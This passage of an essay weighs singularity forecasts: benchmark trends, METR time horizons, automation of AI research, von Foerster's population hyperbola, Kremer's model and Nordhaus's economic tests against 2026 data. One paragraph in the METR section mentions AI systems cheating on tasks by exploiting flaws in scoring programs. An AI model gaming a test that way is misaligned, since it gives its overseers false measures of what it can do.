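Thorstad uses these results to argue against the singularity hypothesis, his name for a sustained intelligence explosion. If exponential growth in computing gives only linear growth in intelligence, then exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and anyone who does has to explain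 what kind of intelligence they mean and why it would give machines the powers that the hypothesis requires.

Kurzweil's curve grows faster than exponentially. If computing power followed it, chess programs gaining 242 Elo points per tenfold increase would improve by about 60 points a year in 2000 and 105 points a year in 2045, which is acceleration but far from an explosion.

The weak point in Thorstad's argument is that it depends on the unit of performance. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. The 242 points gained from ten times the computing power therefore multiply a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. If computing power grows exponentially, the rating rises linearly but the odds grow exponentially. Neither unit is the true measure of chess ability, let alone of intelligence. His more modest claim, that performance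 grows less than proportionally to computing power, still holds when performance is measured in odds, because the odds grow less than tenfold.

Thorstad anticipates the complaint that his metrics are imperfect, and invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to produce others that show consistent exponential growth. He accepts that new abilities sometimes appear in sudden jumps, much as Finney's threshold would suggest, but thinks nobody has shown that these jumps make a singularity likely.

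### Test scores and their ceilings

A forecaster can measure capability directly instead of inferring it from hardware, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. But most benchmarks have a maximum score. In protein folding, for example, one score compares a predicted structure with the one found by experiment, and 100 is a perfect match. Thompson and colleagues report a score of 92 by 2021. At their rate of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing, a little more than one further tenfold increase would bring the score to 100. A program that then became a thousand times faster, or learned to design new proteins, would still score 100.

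A test's maximum score distorts the trend well before any program reaches it. Suppose each new program halves the remaining error on a test scored out of 100, so that the scores run 92, 96, 98, 99. Each gain is half the one before, although the programs are improving at a constant rate. A forecaster who plots the scores would conclude that progress was ending. Replacing the test with a harder one makes room for improvement again, but it also starts a new series that can't simply be joined to the old one.

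The research organisation Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to join such series together. Its researchers fit a statistical model to the results of many AI systems on many benchmarks, giving each system a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. They can then compare two systems that never took the same test through others that took both tests. When every recent system scores close to 100 percent on an easy benchmark, the results barely distinguish them, so harder benchmarks determine the scores at the top.

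The zero point and unit of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Ten-point gains are roughly comparable across the scale, but a system that scores 150 is not 50 percent more capable than one that scores 100. Percentage growth rates for the index are therefore meaningless and can't be used in the formula for a pole. The scores of older systems can also change when Epoch adds results and refits the model. A single score also hides unevenness across skills, which matters if lacking one skill is enough to keep a system from doing research alone.

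METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in hours. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimate the time for some tasks that nobody has completed under observation. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

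A time horizon is measured in hours, which have a real zero and no upper limit, so it can grow exponentially or faster. This is the sort of metric that Thorstad asked for. In practice, the supply of long tasks limits how long a horizon can be measured. If a test set has only a handful of tasks longer than a day, and a system completes most of them, its horizon is more than a day, but the data can't show how much more. Long tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each one.

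An AI system may also cheat, passing a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program rather than doing the work. Counting such runs as successes inflates the horizon, while counting them as failures may understate what the system could have done without cheating. Because there are few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change the estimate substantially.

Errors in the growth rate affect a forecast more than errors in the current value. A system with a horizon of eight hours needs about eight doublings to reach a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. That takes 32 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 64 months if it doubles every eight. If the true starting horizon were four hours, the system would need only one more doubling, which would add four to eight months.

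The time people take on a task also becomes harder to use as a measure as machines overtake people. This happened earlier in chess, where Thompson and colleagues rated programs by their games against people up to 2006 and by games between programs after that. The best program of July 2021 had a rating of 3,547, against 2,882 for the highest human rating ever, which implies odds of about 46 to one in the program's favor. Ratings could keep rising because programs could play each other. If no person can solve a research problem, there is no human time to measure, and there is no obvious opponent to replace the person.

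### How much of AI research AI does

For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant capability is the ability to do AI research. A laboratory can measure its automation by the share of the work that AI systems do or by how much faster the work goes, and these measures can give very different impressions. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if nine tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Similarly, a laboratory that automates a quarter of its researchers' working time can work at most one-third faster, and it must automate at least half to double its speed. Increasing the automated share from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit from ten times to 100 times. A steady rise in this share could therefore produce little acceleration for years and a great deal at the end.

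The share of work done by AI also means different things depending on which work is counted. If writing code takes a fifth of researchers' time, a laboratory whose AI systems write all of its code saves only that fifth, which can speed up its research by at most 25 percent. Better code might add to the speedup, and time spent checking the code would reduce it.

Speed is the better test, but a laboratory has to separate the contribution of AI from that of more money and more chips. Moore's law shows why, since progress stayed steady while the research behind each improvement became much less productive. The evidence would be convincing if improvements of the same size took half as long with the same staff and computing power, and if this continued over several rounds. Companies that build AI have the records for such a test but also a strong interest in its result, so outside checks would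 be valuable.

Even a proven speed-up leads to an explosion only if AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that every doubling of capability also doubles the rate of effective research, but that each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes 18 months and the one after that about 13 months. The endless series adds up to eight years, so the curve has a pole at that point even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals lengthen from two years to three and then four and a half, and no explosion follows.

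This answers part of Thorstad's case, because diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration. It also identifies the quantity a forecaster would need to estimate. A small error in that estimate can change the forecast from a pole in eight years to no pole.

The time needed to complete one round also limits growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and concludes that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time quickly approaches zero. In the eight-year example, if training and testing a new system always takes at least six months, the sixth doubling reaches that minimum. From then on, capability doubles every six months, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

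### Whether one technology is enough

These measures all describe computing and AI, but a singularity is supposed to change much more than that. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) argues that forecasters shouldn't mistake the growth of a single technology for the growth of civilisation's functional complexity, roughly the range of things it can do. Investors put resources into whichever industry is holding the others back, so it grows very fast for a while, then stops being the bottleneck and matters less.

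They prefer indicators that are not tied to a single technology. The number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25 years. They conclude that civilisation's complexity doubles about every 20 years, some 20 times more slowly than computing and other fast-moving technologies. They expect this doubling time to remain stable, so in their forecast complexity never becomes infinite at a finite date.

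Their indicators have obvious faults. A patent can protect a trivial change, and scientists can divide one finding among several papers. Sharov and Gordon also thought in 2013 that computing had become a cheap commodity and was no longer the key constraint in most applications. Developers of large AI systems have since run short of computing power, so an industry can become a bottleneck again.

The main reply to them is that AI may differ from other fast-growing technologies because it can do research. Cheaper DNA sequencing speeds up biology, but a system that could do the work of scientists and engineers might speed up every field, including those now holding the others back. Sharov and Gordon's own history of life contains a precedent. They estimate that genome complexity doubled about every 376 million years until brains took over much of the storage and processing of information, and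 that brain size in the human lineage then doubled about every three million years. Someone who measured only genomes would have missed this change, since Sharov and Gordon find no difference in genetic complexity between a mouse and a human.

The precedent shows that one new way of processing information can change the overall pace, but not that AI will do so. Sharov and Gordon expect people to keep control of resources and find new work operating each new technology, in which case human labour would continue to limit the pace. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would come from many technologies interacting rather than from computing alone. Automated researchers would still have to wait for clinical trials, new factories and power stations, and producing ideas faster would not shorten all of these waits in proportion.

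## World output and population over the long run

World output and world population reflect the combined effects of every technology, so neither has the fault that Sharov and Gordon found in measures of computing. They are also among the few quantities with estimates going back thousands of years, while Kurzweil's record of computing starts around 1900. An exponential and a hyperbola look alike over a few decades, so telling them apart requires checking whether the growth rate keeps rising for centuries.

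The output and population series are not fully independent. Nobody measured output in Roman times, so compilers of long-run figures mostly multiply estimated population by an assumed income per person. Because they hold that income near subsistence until industrialisation, their output figures before about 1800 largely track population.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Biologists often describe populations with the logistic curve, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle follow it because they compete for the same food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might do the opposite. People can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. So they let the growth rate rise with the population N:

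growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the pole and K sets the scale. If k is 1, this is the simple hyperbola.

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from others. The best fit had k = 0.990, K = 179 billion and the pole at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically lay about 7 percent from the curve. The decimal 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, but the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032, so the exact day is not meaningful.

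Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that von Foerster designed the equation to reach its conclusion. He has a point, because the formula has a pole for any positive k, so fitting it to data could move the date very far off but not remove it. Still, near-exponential growth would have produced a very large k, so a value this close to 1 shows that the estimates did not grow near-exponentially.

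The paper also claimed that, by applying the same method to the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins only reflect how precisely each period's data would have fixed the formula's constants, and leave out the chance that people would stop behaving in a way that fits it. Extended backwards in time, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

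The table compares the formula with mid-year United Nations figures reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The 2026 figures are UN projections.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, UN (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
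| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 | about 270% | 0.8% |

Growth peaked at 2.28 percent in 1963 and fell below the formula's rate in 1974. The population was then 12 percent above the curve, so it took two decades of slower growth to bring it below, in 1993 or 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), also dates the lag from about 1993. He adds that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, had the population still ahead in 1994, but revisions to the estimates could explain the difference. For almost 20 years after the growth rate fell below the formula's, anyone who checked only the population would have thought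 the forecast was succeeding.

The economic demographer Dean Spears, interviewed for Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), thinks the forecast was wrong about why the population had grown. It grew because more children survived, not because people had started having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), women now have 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in the 1960s.

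Von Foerster and colleagues wrote in their headline that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They wanted to stop this growth with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes. Spears thinks most of that fall would have happened without the coercive policies that some governments adopted.

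The UN expects population to peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility has probably already dropped below the level needed to replace each generation, and on present trends they expect a peak near 9 billion by 2056. In both projections, the growth rate falls to zero this century, whereas under the hyperbola it would have become infinite.

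### Kremer's model and his two tests

The coalition argument explained only loosely why more people should mean faster growth. Kremer gave a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Sandberg sets out its equations, which work as follows:

1. Output Y depends on technology A and population L, while land stays fixed: Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α). The constant α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much crowding reduces the return to extra workers. Doubling the population less than doubles output.
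2. Population grows until output per person is down to subsistence. Setting Y/L to a fixed level and solving for L makes population proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one half, technology that is 1 percent better feeds 1 percent more people.
3. More people have more ideas, and new ideas build on old ones, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population: A′/A = BL, where B is a constant.
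4. Population's growth rate is (1−α)/α times technology's, which gives L′/L = [B(1−α)/α]L.

The last line is a hyperbola. A population ten times as large grows ten times as fast.

Kremer tested this by comparing the growth rate of world population with its size from one million BC to 1990. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the annual growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. Von Foerster's formula implies nearly the same slope, since it gives a growth rate of 1.6 percent at 3 billion people. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence, because both results are based on much the same history.

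His other, more ingenious test relies on the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have advanced furthest. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together supported roughly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out.

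The model predicts this ordering, which doesn't depend on guesses about growth in the Stone Age. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have raised its population density even if larger populations didn't produce more ideas. The test supports a link between population and technology much better than it supports an exact proportion between them, which the date of a pole depends on.

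### Different dates from much the same history

Later writers fitted different curves to the long record. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted world population, world output and stock-market indices, allowing for waves around the main trend that shorten as the pole approaches. They put the pole at 2052, give or take ten years. They had four more decades of data than von Foerster, including the slowdown in growth, which tends to push a fitted pole later.

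David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the modeling of long-run growth. In his model, output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks also change its path, and their effects carry forward. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and the median simulated path became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that growth is unstable over the long run and could speed up sharply or collapse, not as a literal prediction for that year.

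Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) combines three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The resulting curve has no pole. The 6.3-year doubling time implies growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached, but it applies only to the industrial component of the fitted curve, and the economy as a whole is a mixture. On this curve, growth accelerates only when one mode takes over from another. Hanson observed that each mode had enlarged output by a factor of a few hundred, or roughly eight doublings, and he thought this weakly suggested that another mode might start within a century.

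Two years earlier, Hanson had got a different date from modern data alone. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he distinguishes an economy where people's impatience limits investment from one where only the world's total wealth limits it and growth can be very fast. From historical growth rates, he inferred that savings, adjusted for the share of returns that investors keep, had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995. Extending that line to 100 percent gave a date around 2150, which he called possible but not obvious.

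Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, extrapolates a model close to Kremer's and gets about 2040.

| Forecast | Main data | Shape | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population since the time of Christ | Hyperbola | 2026 ± 5.5 |
| Heylighen | Population and technology | Hyperbola | About 2040 |
| Roodman | Output since 10,000 BC | Hyperbolic growth with shocks | 2047 (median) |
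| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output, stock indices | Hyperbolic growth with waves | 2052 ± 10 |
| Hanson (1998) | Growth rates since 1750 | Slow mode, then fast mode | About 2150 |
| Hanson (2000) | Output over two million years | Successive exponentials | No pole |

The margins of error describe uncertainty within each model. Choosing a different model can move the date by more than a century or give no date at all.

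### How much the ancient figures can support

Estimates of world population in the year 1 compiled by the US Census Bureau range from 170 million to 400 million. Von Foerster's formula gives only 95 million. The 7 percent scatter he reported measured how closely the formula matched the 24 estimates he and his colleagues had accepted, and those estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

Errors this large can change which curve fits. Estimates for 1700 run from about 600 million to 680 million, so population grew somewhere between 1.5-fold and fourfold over the preceding 17 centuries. Von Foerster's formula requires sixfold growth. Steady growth at Hanson's farming rate, one doubling every 909 years, gives 3.7-fold, within the range. (His rate is for output, but output and population grew together while incomes were flat.) A hyperbola with other constants could also fit, so these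 figures are evidence against von Foerster's curve but not enough to choose between the two families.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that figures from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show growth speeding up smoothly, and that without them most of the acceleration comes from a single event, the Industrial Revolution. A history with a few growth spurts, including one around the adoption of farming and another around industrialization, may fit the data just as well.

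Population grew by less than a tenth of a percent a year through most of the farming era and by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. A defender of the hyperbola can argue that bad data couldn't have created so large an acceleration, since no plausible revision of Roman population closes that gap. I think this is right, but Garfinkel doesn't dispute that growth rose enormously. He doubts that it rose smoothly, and the forecast depends on that. Another acceleration is the normal continuation if growth has always sped up as the economy got larger. But if growth sped up twice, for two particular reasons, another acceleration would require a third reason, and two examples aren't enough to predict when it will happen.

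Data are sparse even for the eighteenth century. Hanson's 1998 table of growth rates bases its income figure for 1750 on two countries, and he warns that the figure is very crude. Adding his growth rates for income and population gives the growth rate of output, which can then be used to calculate the pole of a simple hyperbola.

| Year | Countries with income data | Growth of output | Implied pole |
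|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.4% | 2000 |
| 1825 | 7 | 1.3% | 1902 |
| 1905 | 29 | 2.2% | 1950 |
| 1995 | More than 100 | 3.4% | 2024 |

If growth were truly hyperbolic, every row would give the same date. Different exponents would change the dates, and the early growth rates may be very inaccurate, but output growth has since slowed to about 3 percent, which gives the 2059 pole calculated earlier. Nordhaus also mostly failed to find an approaching singularity in more formal tests on recent data.

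### Whether the slowdown settles it

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, argues that although nothing becomes infinite at a pole, the pole can help predict when the growth trend will shift. Population fits this claim poorly, because its growth trend shifted between 1963 and 1974, half a century before the pole.

Johansen and Sornette interpreted the slowdown in population growth as the start of the transition, since physical systems often depart from the ideal curve as they near a critical point. They dated the peak in growth to 1970, about 80 years before their pole, a gap of only about 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied. They may be right, but then faster growth and slower growth would both count in favour of the theory, and an allowance of 80 years is too wide for forecasting whether the event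 will happen in 2052.

Sandberg also describes an older model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, which includes population, technology and nonrenewable resources. Growth starts out hyperbolic in every case, so the early part of the curve gives little indication of what follows. If resources run short first, population levels off and probably declines. If population gets large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential, which is very fast but does not reach infinity in finite time. If recycling improves before either happens, the hyperbolic growth merely lasts longer.

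Heylighen replies that growth moved from the number of people to what each person can do. He argues that parents switched from having many children to investing heavily in a few, who live longer and contribute more, so technology can keep accelerating after population stops doing so. This is a reasonable account of what families did, but it replaces the original measure after that measure failed, so the new one needs its own test.

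A rough test of Heylighen's version uses a hyperbola that passes through the actual population in 1993 and has its pole in 2040. By mid-2026 the curve reaches 19 billion. There are only 8.3 billion people, so the average person would have to contribute 2.3 times as much as in 1993 to keep the total on the curve. Output per person is an imperfect stand-in for human potential, but at 2 percent a year it has grown about 1.9-fold, not far below the required 2.3. By mid-2035, however, the required multiple is 6.5, and reaching it from 2.3 would take growth of about 12 percent a year per person. Heylighen's version has therefore not failed in the way von Foerster's has, but it will soon require growth that no large economy has sustained.

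A pole doesn't strictly require population growth either. Sandberg describes an extension of Kremer's model in which machines and other capital contribute to research alongside people. Let θ measure how strongly existing technology speeds up new discoveries, and β how strongly capital does. If θ + β > 1, technology can become infinite in finite time even with a fixed population. This condition is hard to check. It depends on the same kind of exponent that determined the date in the general equation for knowledge, and the falling productivity of semiconductor research is one reason to doubt that θ is large.

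In *1960*, Alexander (2019) interprets this history as a singularity that the demographic slowdown cancelled. More people had produced more ideas, which led to more food, which supported more people. This loop broke when richer societies stopped using their gains to raise more children. Alexander suggests that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. In Kremer's equations, L could then grow as fast as people can build and run machines, without the delay of raising children. Population data can't be used to predict when the loop would restart, because the new loop's speed would depend on how much an artificial researcher costs and how many useful ideas it produces, and the data include neither.

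## Economic signs of an approaching singularity in current data

If machines were starting to replace workers across the economy, the owners of the machines would collect a growing share of national income, and computers and software would make up more of businesses' capital. These changes could show up in the data before growth accelerated. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus listed such signs and checked them against US data. He had circulated a first version of the paper in 2015, and the final one appeared in 2021. He defines the singularity as the point where the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year.

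### Growth that accelerates without faster innovation

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. He argues that this may not do much for the wider economy, since people can't eat electronic output and production also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how far cheap computing can replace those other inputs.

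The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms shift towards computing when it becomes cheaper relative to labour. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper and firms respond by using 1.25 percent more of it per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. Computing then takes a growing share of firms' costs even though its price is falling. If firms use only 0.7 percent more, the elasticity is 0.7 and computing's share shrinks.

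In Nordhaus's model, labour and information capital together produce all output, which grows at the rate

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L)

Here g is a growth rate, Y is output, A is the quality of capital, K is its quantity, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. If the elasticity is below one, α falls towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce. If it is exactly one, α stays constant and growth is steady. If it is above one, α rises towards one, so the fastest-improving input accounts for a growing share of the total. Because the economy also produces capital, extra output adds to the capital stock, and growth accelerates even though the quality of capital improves at a constant rate.

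Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth passes 200 percent a year, the top of his chart. Wages also eventually grow very fast, although labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nordhaus calls the growth rate unbounded, but his equations, like Kurzweil's curve, never reach infinity at a finite date, so the model gives a date only for reaching a chosen threshold.

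The date is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes about 80 percent. The share was roughly 40 percent in Nordhaus's latest data. For it to go from 40 to 80 percent, capital's income must rise sixfold relative to labour's. With an elasticity of σ, this requires quality-adjusted capital per worker to grow by a factor of 6^(σ/(σ−1)). The last column below assumes that this capital grows by a steady 15 percent a year, with about 10 percentage points from better machines and 5 from more of them.

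| Elasticity | Rise in capital per worker | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36-fold | 26 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 38 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 64 |
| 1.1 | 363 million-fold | 141 |
| 1 or less | No rise is enough | Never |

### Nordhaus's six tests

| Sign | US data | Verdict | Date on present trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Estimates on both sides of one | Ambiguous | None |
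| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None |
| Rising capital share | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up since 1960, though the share of computers and similar equipment fell recently | Positive | More than a century away |
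| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure. Nordhaus reviews published estimates that include 0.7 for US manufacturing and about 1.25 for a broader set of data. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology has favoured capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if he allows for it steadily favouring one of them. The calculation above gives more than 170 years until the acceleration if the elasticity is 1.08, and no acceleration if it is 0.66. For information capital alone, he finds an elasticity above one over the long run, but only 0.6 for computers since 2000.

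There is also good reason to doubt that any past estimate will hold, because these figures describe machines that still needed people to work alongside them. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft, where cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite. A system that can do an entire job is a much closer substitute for a worker than one that does half of it, so the elasticity could rise sharply just as the singularity approached. Extrapolating the old trends would then give a date that is far too late.

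Nordhaus got the date of 2100 by assuming that the capital share would keep rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, its average rate since 2000, until it reached 80 percent. At the average rate since 1990, only about 0.2 points a year, it would get there around 2215. More recent data hardly change his result. US labour's share of output in nonfarm business fell to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That leaves 47 percent for everything else, which would reach 80 percent in 2096 if it rose by 0.47 points a year.

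"Everything else" includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the incomes of the self-employed. Some economists whom Nordhaus cites attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement error, so computers may have contributed little to it.

Nordhaus's last test is for productivity growth that statisticians have missed. If they greatly underestimated how fast computers are improving, airlines, for example, would be using far more computing than the figures record, and their extra output would look like an unexplained rise in airline productivity. If this were widespread, productivity growth would be accelerating in industries outside information technology. Productivity among computer and electronics makers grew by an average of 8 percent a year from 1987 to 2014, but he found no broad acceleration elsewhere.

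He also checked whether consumers might drive an acceleration by shifting spending towards goods that are getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, the categories with the fastest-falling prices slightly lost share. This slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, considered two further signs from the published paper, faster wage growth and rapidly falling capital prices, neither of which had appeared. One participant said that economic arguments of this kind would lead him to put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. One objection in the discussion was that Nordhaus uses a fairly short run of data and a model with strong assumptions about technology.

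In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson takes the failed tests as evidence against the model. He counts four of the six predictions as rejected by the data, and adds that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. He notes that other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits better. His reading is more damaging than Nordhaus's own, because the tests show that the singularity is a long way off only if the model is right. If it is wrong, the extrapolated dates of a century or more have no basis, and the singularity could come sooner, later or never.

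The model also leaves out the mechanism that Good and Vinge had in mind. In the model, capital improves by 10 percent a year whatever happens, so AI never speeds up research.

### The Stanford tracker

Nordhaus wanted his tests to serve as a running scoreboard. Stanford researchers launched one in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and have since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The latest readings, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), are from 1 July.

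| Evidence of explosive growth | US indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of private business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; primary energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

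Total factor productivity is output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. The supply-chain measures give the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital, counting every supplier along the way. If this share reached 100 percent, machines would be making more machines with no human labour at any stage. The lab tracks it for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share, and neither is rising.

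The first edition of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had two strong readings, three mild and seven neutral. Real interest rates have since moved from neutral to mild. Overall, the researchers still see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

They rate each indicator as follows:

1. They fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997, allowing for the tendency of good and bad years to cluster.
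2. They use the fitted trend to simulate many alternative histories, and refit the trend to each. This shows how uncertain the trend is.
3. From each refitted trend, they take the level in 2010 and simulate the years after 2019 as fluctuations around that level.
4. They compare the actual data, averaged over a year, with the simulated range. A reading at or above the 80th percentile is mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th is strong. A reading at or below the 20th counts against a transformation.

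The strong ratings are less impressive than they sound because the third step compares each series with its 2010 level. A series that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore earn a strong rating without speeding up. For example, a share that stood at 40 percent in 2010 and gained 0.3 points every year would reach 44.8 percent by 2026. If it normally strays about 2 points from its level, the new reading is 2.4 standard deviations above the 2010 figure, well past the 95th percentile. The lab chose this design so that persistent trends would count. But it describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, and those trends began long before modern AI.

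Some positive readings also occur by chance. An indicator with no trend has a one in five chance of reaching at least the mild category, so a dozen of them would produce 2.4 such readings on average. The July edition has six, which is more than expected by chance, but the indicators overlap heavily, and a boom in building data centres could raise several of them together. Computing equipment's share of business equipment is rated mild because it has risen back to a level it last had in the early 2000s.

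The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. It considers the elasticity of substitution too hard to estimate promptly and consistently, and it has no regularly updated source for productivity that the national accounts miss. It hopes to add the test of unmeasured productivity later, using its own project to measure the benefits of free goods.

It dropped the capital-output ratio because the ratio could move either way. Nordhaus expects capital to rise relative to output, while the Stanford researchers expect it to fall eventually, since each unit of capital would produce ever more. Both can be right in Nordhaus's model, depending on how one counts capital. If a computer that is twice as good counts as two computers, the ratio rises 32-fold while capital's share goes from 40 to 80 percent. If one counts only the resources used to build the computer, output per unit of capital eventually grows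 by 10 percent a year, and the ratio falls.

### US growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, its fastest growth in three years (The Standard, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*, 2026). Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8 percent. Much of the increase in business investment went into AI, but building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it runs raises productivity.

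Productivity is the better test. Output per hour in nonfarm business rose at annualised rates of 2.1 percent in the second quarter and 3.6 percent in the third. Quarterly rates vary widely, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is slower than the revised figures of 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025 reported in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The productivity release predates the government's increase in its estimate of third-quarter output growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so the 2026 figure may well be revised up.

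US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. A hyperbola with the earlier growth rate reaches its pole around 2080, and one with the later rate reaches it around 2069. The US figures therefore move the date closer, whereas the global productivity figures move it further away. But US productivity also grew by close to 3 percent a year in the decade after 1995, which implied a pole around 2033, and then growth slowed.

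In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs of broad transformation in aggregate output and employment. It described an economy reorganising around AI, with the real effects concentrated in certain areas.

### What output statistics miss

National accounts value most things at the price people pay, so a free service adds little however useful it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning its value to US users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. That is a little over half a percent of US output. Counting it in output would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the roughly three years since ChatGPT came out.

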